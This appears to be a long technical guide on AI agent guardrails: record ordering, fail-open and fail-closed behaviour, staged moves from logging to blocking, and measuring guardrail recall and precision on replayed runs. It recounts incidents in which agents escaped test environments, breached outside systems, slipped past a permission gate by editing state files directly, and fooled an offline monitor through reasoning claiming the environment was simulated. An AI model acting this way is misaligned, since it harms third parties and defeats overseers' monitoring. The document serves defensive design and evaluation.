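Developers have to record the identifiers before anything goes wrong. In its monitoring guide, OpenAI tells developers to preserve request and response identifiers, along with tool calls and their own application's records, when the monitoring system stops an agent. Dai and colleagues used such identifiers to retrieve the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. This check is particularly strong because the company that runs the agent can't alter the provider's copies.

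Each agent also needs its own account, because when agents share one, a service's log may show what the account did but not which agent did it. In a technical report on its July 2026 incident, in which agents broke out of a security test and into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI says many research workloads had shared one credential for an internal software service. It has since removed that credential from new workloads. A gateway that all the agents use can also help show which agent acted. Wang and colleagues describe one that intercepts the calls agents delegate to each other and to outside services, and keeps an identifier for each delegation.

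Mismatched clocks cause subtler errors by making events appear out of order. If the contractor's clock runs four seconds fast, an email sent two seconds before a guardrail blocked the run will appear to have been sent two seconds after the block, as though the agent had bypassed it. Both organisations should synchronise their clocks to the same source and record how far off they may be. Where the order of events matters, the links between steps are better evidence than the timestamps, since a tool call can't come before the model reply that requested it.

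Shared records still need someone responsible for checking them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The environments had an open path to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic writes that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It now asks such partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. Whoever checks the records also needs to know which runs exist. Anthropic's first review missed a set of runs with internet access, and the company found them only while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

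The owner of a log also decides how much of it outsiders see. When METR (2026) investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Redwood Research, which took part, says OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts from that period. But outside investigators can't tell how complete a log is from a selection its owner made. The company and its email contractor should settle in their contract who keeps which records, in what format, and who can demand the full set after an incident. These terms will be harder to negotiate once they suspect each other of causing the problem.

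## Choosing which guardrails block at once and which only log at first

A new guardrail can refuse actions from its first day, or it can run in log-only mode, where it records what it would have refused but lets the actions go ahead. The company in the running example must choose a mode for each kind of action its operations agent takes. In both modes, the records are reliable only if the software writes them in the right order.

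### The order of steps within one action

For each tool call, the software around the agent should do the following:

1. Record the proposed call.
2. Pass it to the guardrail for a verdict.
3. Record the verdict, and wait until the storage system confirms that it has saved the entry.
4. Carry out the call or refuse it.
5. Record the result.

The software records the proposal first, so if an unusually long command crashes the guardrail, engineers still have the input they need to find the fault.

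*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a paper on applying company policies to agents, treats judging a call after it has run as a fallback. This is the only option when the agent runs on another company's service that provides logs but no way to intercept actions.

Waiting for the storage system in step 3 slows the agent down, so some designs queue the verdict and save it later. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives an invented example of the risk. A guardrail allows a $450 refund and the agent issues it, but then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries, so nobody can find out who authorized the refund.

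Shaw also tested how often this happens, using a service that judges tool calls and saves each verdict in a hash chain. A test program sent 30 requests a second and kept its own list of the answers, while Shaw killed the database partway through. When the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, five runs lost a total of 7 verdicts that the program had already received, with at least one lost in each run. The hash chain still passed its check each time, because a shortened chain is still valid. When the database saved each entry before confirming it, Shaw found no missing verdicts in 70 runs, which covered 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault.

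The safe order slows each verdict, but this company would hardly notice the delay. On Shaw's laptop, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time for each verdict. One customer's chain could still handle about 58 verdicts a second, and the operations agent makes only one call every 13 seconds on average. A service with thousands of busy agents might have to spread them over several chains or save entries in batches.

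A recorded "allow" doesn't prove the action took place. In Shaw's tests, 3.6% of verdicts arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client software would already have stopped waiting. A log without step 5 could therefore list deletions that never ran. If the software crashes between steps 4 and 5, someone has to check the database's own log before repeating the call, because a repeated refund could pay the customer twice.

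The software should also run the exact call it recorded in step 1. If it has the agent write the command again after the verdict, the agent may write a different one.

### When the guardrail or the log is down

When the software can't get a verdict from a guardrail, it either lets the call go ahead, which is called failing open, or refuses it, which is called failing closed.

Grafana's guards fail open by default, according to *Set up guards*, the documentation for a monitoring product. The customer's software waits up to five seconds for the guard service and proceeds if the request fails, unless the customer has set `hooks.failOpen` to false. The default is understandable, since otherwise an outage at Grafana would halt its customers' agents. But a customer who relies on a guard to stop deletions has no protection during an outage unless someone has changed the setting. Grafana makes the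 opposite choice for redacting stored data. If redaction is on and Grafana has no rules to apply, it rejects incoming records so that it never stores the unredacted text.

The product Shaw tested also fails open by default, even for agents whose policy is meant to block. A company that buys a guardrail should therefore check this setting before relying on the product.

A guardrail can also fail open because of a programming mistake. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of agent software, describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The check uses a language model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the six paths through the code allow the call, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if they received an error, but the check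 has already turned the error into an ordinary "allow". Engineers can look for such faults by disconnecting the guardrail, or sending it an empty reply, and checking whether a test deletion goes ahead.

Some guardrails fail closed, meaning they block the action when the check itself fails. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that stops coding agents from sending out sensitive data. The system blocks the prompt if the classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable answer or can't be reached, because leaked data can't be recalled, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple rules for tool calls, such as whether a cancellation is allowed. If a rule crashes, the software logs the error and lets the call through, to avoid adding false blocks. Letting the call through is reasonable for a cancellation that staff can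 reverse, but not for a call that could leak data.

Failing closed can also do a lot of damage. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a guardrail built into the operating system that refuses every tool call by every agent while its checking model is unavailable. An hour-long outage would block about 280 of the operations agent's calls, possibly including one to restart a failing server.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, reduces this problem by approving a few emergency actions in advance, including stopping, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. For the operations agent, the equivalent might be pausing its own run, checking a server's status and calling an engineer. Engineers also need a way to restart the guardrail without its approval.

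Making this choice for each type of action is better than making it once for the whole agent. Deletions should stop when either the guardrail or the log is down, but status checks can continue. Before letting a call through without a guardrail verdict, the software should save a gap marker, a note that the call ran unchecked, in a local file that the agent can't edit. The software can send the marker to the main log later.

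Shaw tested this arrangement with 17,810 calls, killing the database, the verdict service or a cache in most of the runs. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow". Every fail-open call that ran left a verdict or a gap marker. Sixty-five calls left both, because the verdict arrived after the client had stopped waiting and run the call. The company should therefore match markers to verdicts by call identifier before counting unchecked calls.

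### From logging to blocking in stages

Between logging and blocking, a company can also have the guardrail warn someone or ask for approval. Each mode produces different information:

| Mode | What happens to a flagged call | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | It goes ahead, and the agent receives no message | How often the guardrail would interrupt work |
| Warn | It goes ahead, and the user or agent receives a message | Whether the message changes what they do next |
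| Ask a person | It waits for approval | What a person thinks of each flagged call |
| Block | The software refuses it | How the agent reacts to a refusal |

A company can't learn from log-only mode how its agent will respond to a refusal. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of tool-call safety, tested agents under the same rules in an "observe" mode and an "enforce" mode. Nothing in the model's instructions or tool responses revealed the rules until the software denied a call, which happened only in enforce mode. A refused agent might choose a safer action, give up, or try the same thing with another tool, so someone should watch its runs closely in the first days of blocking.

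Asking a person to approve each flagged call takes a lot of time if the guardrail raises many false alarms. The guardrail in the running example flags about 1,090 calls a month, which would take about 36 hours to review at two minutes each. People also approve calls they should reject, as Anthropic's paid testers did with the planted commands. Approval is therefore a weak substitute for blocking when a mistake would be severe.

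Web browsers have had a log-only mode for security rules for years. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) describes how web developers can set a policy that controls which resources a page can fetch or execute. A site can send its policy in a header that browsers enforce, or in one called `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, which tells the browser to report what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. A site can send both, so it can keep enforcing its current policy while it tests a stricter one. The operations team could likewise enforce one version of a guardrail while logging what a stricter version would have blocked.

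Kubernetes is a system for running applications across many servers in basic units called pods. It offers three modes for its rules on pods. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, "enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the rules, "audit" allows it but adds a note to the audit log, and "warn" allows it but shows the user a warning. Administrators can set a different level of strictness for each mode, such as enforcing the "baseline" level while warning about anything that breaks the stricter "restricted" level. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends using audit and warn to gather information without breaking existing workloads.

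*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company-wide AI gateway whose operators use the same approach. They always record usage and have a separate switch for enforcement, so they can try a new limit on real traffic before it blocks anything. This helps because a new limit also counts usage from earlier in the current period. If an agent had already sent 120 emails in a month and the company then began enforcing a monthly limit of 100, the agent's next email would fail.

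### How email security got stuck at logging

The best evidence on what happens to log-only stages comes from email. DMARC is a standard that helps domain owners stop others from forging their addresses. In a published policy, the owner asks receiving servers to do one of three things with messages that fail the authentication checks: take no action ("none"), treat them as suspicious, which usually means sending them to the spam folder ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). The owner can also request reports on the failures.

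In *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, Herr and Levine (2026) advise domain owners to begin with "none" and read the reports, because it's easy to overlook a server or an outside firm that sends mail on the company's behalf. Owners must fix those legitimate senders, which may take many months, before asking for quarantine or rejection.

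In the standard, Herr and Levine discourage "reject" for domains whose users post to mailing lists. A genuine message relayed by a list can fail the checks. If the receiving server rejects it, the list's software may treat the recipient's address as no longer working and unsubscribe that person. Herr and Levine advise owners who want "reject" anyway to spend at least a month on "none" and just as long on "quarantine", then compare the results.

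Many domains never reach full enforcement. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports that 458,467 of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record in July 2026. Of those, only 46.9% applied quarantine or rejection to all failing mail, a share that had fallen slightly over the previous month. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* finds, in a different sample, that over a third of domains using DMARC were still only monitoring.

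These snapshots include owners who had only just started, so following the same domains over time is useful. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) scanned 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 domains were receiving reports without enforcing a policy on all their mail. Eight months later, 1,257 of these had moved to quarantine and 968 to full rejection, 11% in total. Most of the others were still only monitoring.

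Some owners have good reasons to wait, such as mailing lists, but many don't even collect the reports. Berezin found that about 90,000 domains, a fifth of those with a record, published one of two nearly identical short records with a policy of "none" and no address for reports. He blames Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules, which required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but not to enforce it. Some owners also lack the time to process reports, including a commenter on his article who runs mail servers for his family and had considered quarantine.

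A company has more control over its own agent than a domain owner has over everyone who sends or relays its mail, so it should find the move to blocking easier. But it can stall for the same reasons. If a customer or auditor asks only whether the company has a guardrail, a log-only one lets it answer yes. Reviewing the flagged calls is also easy to put off. Each log-only guardrail therefore needs a named person to read its results and a date for deciding what to do with it.

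### Why log first, and why block first

The main reason to log first is that untested rules often stop legitimate work. In the running example, the guardrail would wrongly block about 1,000 calls a month, or 33 a day. Engineers who couldn't get their servers restarted would soon look for a way to turn the guardrail off, and turning it off would also remove the company's protection against bad deletions.

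*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a log-only trial in which one rule treated repeated boilerplate as a sign that the agent had made up content. In its first run on live data, the rule wrongly flagged star ratings, which about ten sources repeated for good reason. The developers changed the rule that day to ignore ratings, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. Their offline tests had shown no false alarms, but those tests contained only four acceptable cases. The 26 days without alarms suggest that the change helped with false alarms, but they provide little evidence of whether the rule would catch a real problem.

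Supporters of blocking first stress actions that can't be undone. hoop.dev's *Why Access Guardrails Matter for AI Policy Enforcement and AI Activity Logging* gives the example of an agent that wipes a production table at two in the morning, before anyone reads the log. In the running example, log-only mode would flag 90 unacceptable calls in a month and let them all through.

hoop.dev sells a product that blocks such actions, so it has a reason to stress this danger and say little about false alarms. The argument about deletions is correct all the same. Obsidian Security also sells blocking tools, and Obsidian Security's *Inline Enforcement vs Passive Monitoring* (2026) declares that "Logging is not control". But the same article calls false alarms the biggest reason that blocking projects fail, and it advises customers to begin in log-only mode and then block first for the agents that could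 do most damage. It gives no figures for those failures. Still, the advice deserves some weight because it could delay the use of the product Obsidian sells.

Both arguments can be right, depending on the action. False alarms may be the larger problem with a server restart, but data loss is clearly the larger problem with a deleted customer table.

### A rule for choosing

The company can compare the losses that blocking prevents with the losses it causes. Let $q$ be the share of calls that are unacceptable, $r$ the guardrail's recall, and $f$ its false alarm rate. Let $L$ be the average loss when an unacceptable call goes ahead, and $C$ the loss from one wrong block.

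A call is unacceptable and flagged with probability $qr$, so blocking saves $qrL$ per call on average. A call is acceptable but flagged with probability $(1-q)f$, so wrong blocks cost $(1-q)fC$ per call. Blocking is worthwhile if

$$q\,r\,L > (1-q)\,f\,C$$

or, after rearranging, if

$$\frac{L}{C} > \frac{(1-q)f}{qr} = \frac{0.9995 \times 0.005}{0.0005 \times 0.9} \approx 11$$

The company should therefore block if one harm costs more than about 11 wrong blocks. This matches the monthly counts of about 1,000 wrong blocks and 90 correct ones. If a wrong block wastes $15 of an engineer's time, blocking saves money when the average harm costs more than about $170. Restoring a dozen customers' accounts would probably cost more than that, but an unnecessary restart of a test server would not.

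The calculation is more useful when done separately for each type of action. If the agent makes 500 deletions a month, of which 5 are unacceptable, and the guardrail has the same recall but a 2% false alarm rate for deletions, it would wrongly block about 10 deletions and rightly block 4.5 on average. The threshold is then about 2 wrong blocks per harm prevented. Blocking is easier to justify here, even though the false alarm rate is four times as high as before, because unacceptable calls are much more common among deletions.

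The rule gives every wrong block the same weight, but the thirtieth in a day may do far more harm than the first if it leads someone to switch the guardrail off. The rule also counts a block as preventing the whole loss, which isn't true if the agent finds another way to do the same thing.

A larger difficulty is that a company with a new guardrail doesn't know $q$, $r$ or $f$. It has to estimate them from records of its own agent's calls, because a vendor's test results come from other agents doing other work. The threshold of 11 wrong blocks per harm assumes that 100 of the monthly calls are unacceptable; it would fall to about 1 if 1,000 were, and rise to about 111 if only 10 were.

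But for some actions, the answer is the same anywhere in that range. If deleting the production database would cost $500,000, one deletion would cost more than 33,000 wrong blocks at $15 each, so the company can decide to block without a month of logs. If a bad settings change costs $200 to fix, that equals only about 13 wrong blocks, and the decision depends on the unknown rates. Logging first makes sense here because the records could change the decision and the company can afford the mistakes it lets through in the meantime.

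Guardrails for severe and irreversible actions should block from the start, on severity alone. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a deletion, a person can approve it a few minutes later, but if it wrongly allows one, there may be no way to recover the data. For these actions, a narrow rule is also a better start than an untested classifier, because engineers can read a rule such as "block any command to drop a production table" and list its legitimate exceptions before they turn it on.

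If a guardrail blocked half of all legitimate deletions, the agent would be of little use for that work. The company should then either narrow the rule or give the job back to people. If the agent never needs to perform an action, removing its permission is better than relying on a guardrail.

The table below applies this to the operations agent. A log-only period should last at least a month so that it includes month-end jobs, and the deadlines allow extra time to review the results. At its deadline, each guardrail changes mode as shown unless the person responsible records a reason to wait. The numbers are starting points for this invented company, which should adjust them to its traffic.

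| Type of action | Starting mode | If the guardrail or log is down | Condition for changing the mode | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting production data | Block, but let an engineer release a call | Stop | Exempt a narrow group, such as expired test accounts, after 20 correct releases | Review after 30 days; keep blocking if nobody decides |
| Sending customer data outside the company | Block, except to approved recipients | Stop | Add a recipient after the data's owner agrees | Review after 30 days; keep blocking if nobody decides |
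| Changing access rights or log settings | Block, and remove the agent's permission | Stop | None | None |
| Sending other emails to outsiders | Ask a person about flagged emails | Hold the emails | Block if reviewed emails show that the harm prevented outweighs the wrong blocks | 60 days, then block flagged emails |
| Restarting production servers | Warn the engineer on duty | Continue with a gap marker | Block if a month of reviewed restarts meets the rule above | 60 days, then ask a person |
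| Changing settings that are easy to restore | Log only | Continue with a gap marker | Block if a month of reviewed changes meets the rule above | 45 days, then ask a person |
| Checking server status | Log only | Continue with a gap marker | Block only if a review finds real harm | 90 days, then remove the guardrail if it has found nothing useful |

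## Testing a guardrail on recorded runs

The company can estimate the share of calls that are unacceptable, the guardrail's recall and its false alarm rate by replay, which means running the guardrail over stored runs to see what it would have flagged. Replay can't harm a live system, and the company can repeat it on the same runs whenever the guardrail changes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Assemble stored runs that cover the agent's current tools and tasks.
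2. Have people label a sample of the actions as acceptable or unacceptable.
3. Run the guardrail on each action, giving it only what it would have had at that moment.
4. Compare the verdicts with the labels, and calculate each error rate with an interval.
5. Check the results in log-only mode on live traffic.

Many companies already have stored runs. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a guardrail in the coding agent Codex, says the software keeps transcripts of the guardrail's sessions by default. It suggests having Codex analyse them before changing a policy. But stored runs may lack something the guardrail needs, such as the user's request. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that checks for such gaps before a replay. The tool scores each recorded decision against six preconditions and reports missing evidence as a finding.

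### Labelling the actions and feeding them to the guardrail

Whoever labels an action needs to know what the user had permitted, because the same command can be acceptable in one run and unacceptable in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on this by presenting each scenario in four authorisation contexts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its auto mode classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history.

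Past user approvals require no extra labeling, and they are a good measure of how rarely a guardrail would interrupt people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guardrail approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Approvals are a poor measure of safety, though, because users approve almost every prompt, and some of the requests the guardrail refused may have been ones the user should have refused too. Two people should therefore label each action separately, without seeing the guardrail's verdict. If they often disagree, the policy itself is probably unclear.

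The replay should also include every route an action can take around the guardrail. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Of the agents' 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents made some of these edits directly to a system's state file, with the same effect as a dangerous command. Auto mode missed 81% of the unacceptable actions overall, but 70% of those that reached the classifier. Replaying recorded actions through the classifier alone would therefore underestimate the miss rate.

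When a guardrail returns an invalid answer, a company should score it according to what its live system would do in that case. If the system would let the action proceed, an invalid answer to an unacceptable action is a miss. *Same Operation, Different Permission* includes invalid answers in its totals, and one guardrail returned them for 67 of 160 test inputs.

Once the set-up works, developers can use replay to settle design questions with little extra work. Anthropic used its labelled actions to decide which inputs to give its classifier. Adding the agent's prose and the output of tools made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic chose tool calls plus the user's messages.

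### Precision and false alarms in the running example

With perfect labels for every call, the operations agent's month would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 1,000 | 198,900 | 199,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 198,910 | 200,000 |

The guardrail's precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. It wrongly flags only one acceptable call in 200, but acceptable calls outnumber unacceptable ones by about 2,000 to one, so eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms. A flag is still useful because it raises the chance that a call is unacceptable from 0.05% to 8%.

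Precision is easy to measure because the company only has to review flagged calls. If reviewers check a random 200 of them, which takes under seven hours at two minutes each, and find 17 unacceptable, precision is probably between 5% and 13%. An artificial test set can give a misleadingly high figure. On a set with 100 unacceptable and 100 acceptable calls, this guardrail would flag 90 of the unacceptable calls and perhaps one of the acceptable ones, for a precision of about 99%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test cases were unacceptable.

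Estimating the false alarm rate requires even less labelling. Nearly all calls are acceptable, so the share of all calls that the guardrail flags (0.545%) is close to the false alarm rate (0.5%). This shortcut doesn't work for action types with many breaches.

A guardrail that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise them in use. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a paper on securing agent software, reports a guardrail with no false alarms on 10,000 generated samples and gives 0.038% as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate. At that rate, the operations agent would have about 77 false alarms a month.

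### Why recall is hard to measure on ordinary traffic

Suppose the company has collected 100 breaches from past runs, and the guardrail flags 90 of them in replay. The estimated recall is 90%, but another 100 breaches would give a slightly different answer. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

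$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, recall is between about 83% and 94%. The guardrail might miss one breach in 17 or one in 6.

The formula assumes that the breaches are independent, but breaches in the same run often come from the same mistake. If the 100 breaches came from 20 runs with five breaches each, and the guardrail caught everything in 18 runs and nothing in the other two, they would count as about 20 independent cases, and the interval would be 70% to 97%. *Same Operation, Different Permission* likewise warns that its 160 test inputs come from only 40 independent scenarios.

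The company should also decide whether to count the dangerous actions a guardrail catches or the runs in which it catches at least one. Trębacz and colleagues report 90.3% recall on invented cases of overreaching, and 96.1% on a separate benchmark where rejecting any one action in a run counts as a catch. If a run contains five dangerous actions and a guardrail has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one in 97% of such runs. A high rate per run is reassuring if the damage builds up slowly, but much less so if the first action can do serious damage, such as deleting the database.

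A harder problem is that recall can be measured only on breaches somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Its classifier caught 43, which by the same formula gives a recall of 70% to 91%, but that interval doesn't account for overreaching that everyone missed. OpenAI describes the same limit in a test of a code-review model, where the test set contained only bugs people had already found. The bias is worst when the known breaches came from the guardrail's own alerts, because its recall on those will be close to 100% however many others it misses.

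The obvious remedy is to check a random sample of the actions the guardrail didn't flag. Suppose reviewers spend 100 hours checking 3,000 of them and find no breach. If a share $p$ of the unflagged actions were breaches, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{3{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

So up to 0.1% of the 198,910 unflagged actions, or about 199, could still be breaches. Recall could then be as low as

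$$\frac{90}{90 + 199} \approx 31\%$$

In this example, the guardrail's true recall is 90% and the reviewers made no mistakes. The guardrail missed only 10 breaches, so a sample of 3,000 unflagged actions would contain none of them about 86% of the time. To show that recall is at least 80%, the reviewers would have to check about 26,500 unflagged actions without finding a breach, which would take about 880 hours. They would probably find at least one of the 10 missed breaches in a sample that size, and would then need an even larger sample.

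Labelling errors can also distort the estimate of recall. If the reviewers wrongly called one acceptable action in a thousand a breach, they would report three breaches in a sample of 3,000. Scaled up, that is 199 misses a month, and the company would conclude that a good guardrail had a recall of 31%. Someone should recheck every breach found in such a sample.

### Finding more breaches to test on

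Reviewers can find misses faster by checking the actions most likely to be breaches. If the guardrail gives scores, the company might divide the same 3,000 checks between the 2,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores and a random 1,000 of the remaining 196,910. If eight of the 10 misses were among those 2,000, the reviewers would find all eight, whereas a purely random sample of 3,000 would usually find none.

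Finding these eight through targeted sampling would help engineers improve the guardrail, but it wouldn't show that few misses remain. The company also couldn't add them to its estimate as if they came from a random sample, because each breach in the random 1,000 would represent about 197 actions, while each one in the high-scoring group represents only itself. Even if the random 1,000 contained no breaches, there could still be up to 590 among the low-scoring actions.

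The company can also focus its review on the actions that matter most, such as deletions. The operations agent makes 500 deletions a month, and reviewers would need about 16 hours to check the roughly 485 that the guardrail doesn't flag. They would then know the guardrail's exact recall on that month's deletions, apart from labelling errors. But only about five deletions a month are unacceptable, so collecting 100 unacceptable ones would take over a year and a half.

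Breaches found without the guardrail, for example through customer complaints or requests to restore a backup, are especially valuable because the guardrail had no part in choosing them. If the company finds 20 such breaches in a year and the guardrail flags 16 of them on replay, its estimated recall is 80%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%.

A company with a large archive can search it for similar cases. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to rule out a recall as low as about 51%, and the scan's designers already knew what the incidents looked like.

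Planted breaches can supply as many test cases as the company wants. Testers insert a dangerous action into a copy of a real run and replay the guardrail on it, so nothing executes. The safety company Apollo Research did this with auto mode in a two-week pilot, giving Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withholding another. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Withholding some attacks matters because engineers can fix the examples they have seen without making the guardrail better at catching new ones.

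Planted cases are also the most likely to be too easy or too hard. Anthropic warns that its 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. Trębacz and colleagues used invented cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones, so their 90.3% has the same weakness. Auto mode missed 81% of breaches in Ji and colleagues' test and 17% in Anthropic's, but the tasks were very different, and neither rate can be used to predict how many it would miss at another company. A company is better off planting breaches that resemble its own near misses, such as a deletion whose condition matches too many customers, and reporting the results separately from those on real breaches.

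### Anthropic's monitors on its own incident runs

In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of several monitors on the three incidents from its misconfigured cybersecurity exercises. In those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company it mistook for its fictional target, and an internal research model gained access to another organisation's system. The exercises had run without the usual safeguards, so Anthropic tested what those safeguards would have done.

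| Guardrail or monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which end the session | Would have blocked it; flagged over 40% of turns | Would have blocked it; flagged over 40% of turns | Would have blocked it; flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode, which refuses single actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions and probably stopped the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions and probably stopped the attack | Would have blocked 7% of actions and might not have prevented harm |
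| Offline monitor, which reviews runs afterwards | Would probably have missed it; flagged about 1% of actions | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have caught it |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

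However, removing the reasoning would not work in every case. The offline monitor caught the internal model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The monitor flagged none of the model's tool calls or their results. A company could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and review any run that either version flags. This should catch both kinds of incident but produce more false alarms.

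The cyber classifiers' perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. They reacted to the exercise's instructions, which openly described an offensive task. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet, when they were still doing what the exercise asked. A classifier that flags both permitted and forbidden hacking will catch every incident of this kind, but it flags too much for Anthropic to use in cybersecurity exercises. Incident runs alone don't give a false alarm rate, so a fair test would also include exercises in which the model stayed within bounds.

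Auto mode had the opposite difficulty with the internal model. It is instructed not to block intended exercises of this type, and the run looked much like one. Even so, a low block rate might have been enough to bring in a person, because auto mode does so after 20 refusals in a session. A 7% block rate over the run's more than 1,200 actions comes to at least 84 refusals. The twentieth might still have come after the harm, depending on where in the run the refusals fell.

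Anthropic also tested a live monitor, built after the incidents, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably caught the behaviour in these runs. This is a useful check that it works, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in future incidents, because Anthropic designed it with this kind of failure in mind.

Auto mode caught two of the three incidents, but three are too few to estimate its recall precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, the result would be consistent with a recall of anywhere from 21% to 94%. But all three came from exercises that the same outside firm had built, so they weren't a random sample. The test is therefore more useful for showing how a monitor can fail than for estimating how often it will.

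### OpenAI's production guardrails on the Hugging Face runs

OpenAI ran similar tests after the Hugging Face incident, and its technical report describes three kinds of evidence.

The most direct test is to replay recorded runs through the guardrail. OpenAI did this with auto-review, the guardrail Trębacz and colleagues describe, on a set of runs from the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and gives no counts, so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval. It's also unclear which actions would have reached the guardrail in real use. Auto-review judges only actions that need permission to go beyond the agent's sandbox, its restricted working environment, but the agents made much of their progress by misusing an internal software service they were allowed to reach. If the replay included requests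 to that service, it could overstate what auto-review would have caught. OpenAI also reports that its cybersecurity safeguards would have flagged the high-risk outputs as unsafe.

OpenAI also ran new tests, using an evaluation it built to measure how often a model compromises systems outside the task. It compared a plain research set-up with the instructions and software that Codex uses in production. In preliminary experiments, the production set-up reduced the rate to less than 1% of the original, so a rate of 20%, for example, would fall below 0.2%. Replaying recorded runs couldn't have produced this result, because different instructions change what the agent does from the first step.

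OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This timing is more informative than a report that the monitoring would have caught the agents, because an alert a day ahead leaves time to stop the run. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, and when staff investigated an earlier one in June, they let the agents continue. OpenAI also expanded this monitoring after the incident, so the result has the same weakness as Anthropic's test of its new live monitor.

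### What the agent would have done after a block

Replay has the same limit as log-only mode, in that it can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what a log can still establish. It depends on how a stricter guardrail would have changed each run:

- If it would have allowed every action, the run would have ended as recorded.
- If it would have ended the run at some step, the log shows the harm up to that step, and the company has to decide what an unfinished task costs.
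- If it would have refused an action and let the agent continue, the log contains nothing about what came next.

If the guardrail would have ended a run, the log must show when the harm occurred. Suppose the operations agent copies customer data at step 5 and the guardrail would have stopped the run at step 9. A log that records only "customer data leaked" would make it look as if the guardrail might have prevented the leak. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper bound on harm by up to 2.5 times.

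Most agent guardrails block an action and let the agent continue. These are the hardest to test on recorded runs, because the recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to the block. Anthropic's replays suggest that this response matters a lot. Auto mode would have blocked similar shares of the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 runs, so Anthropic restarted the models from some of the blocked steps to see what they would do next. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. These experiments were limited, and Anthropic doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got past the guardrail.

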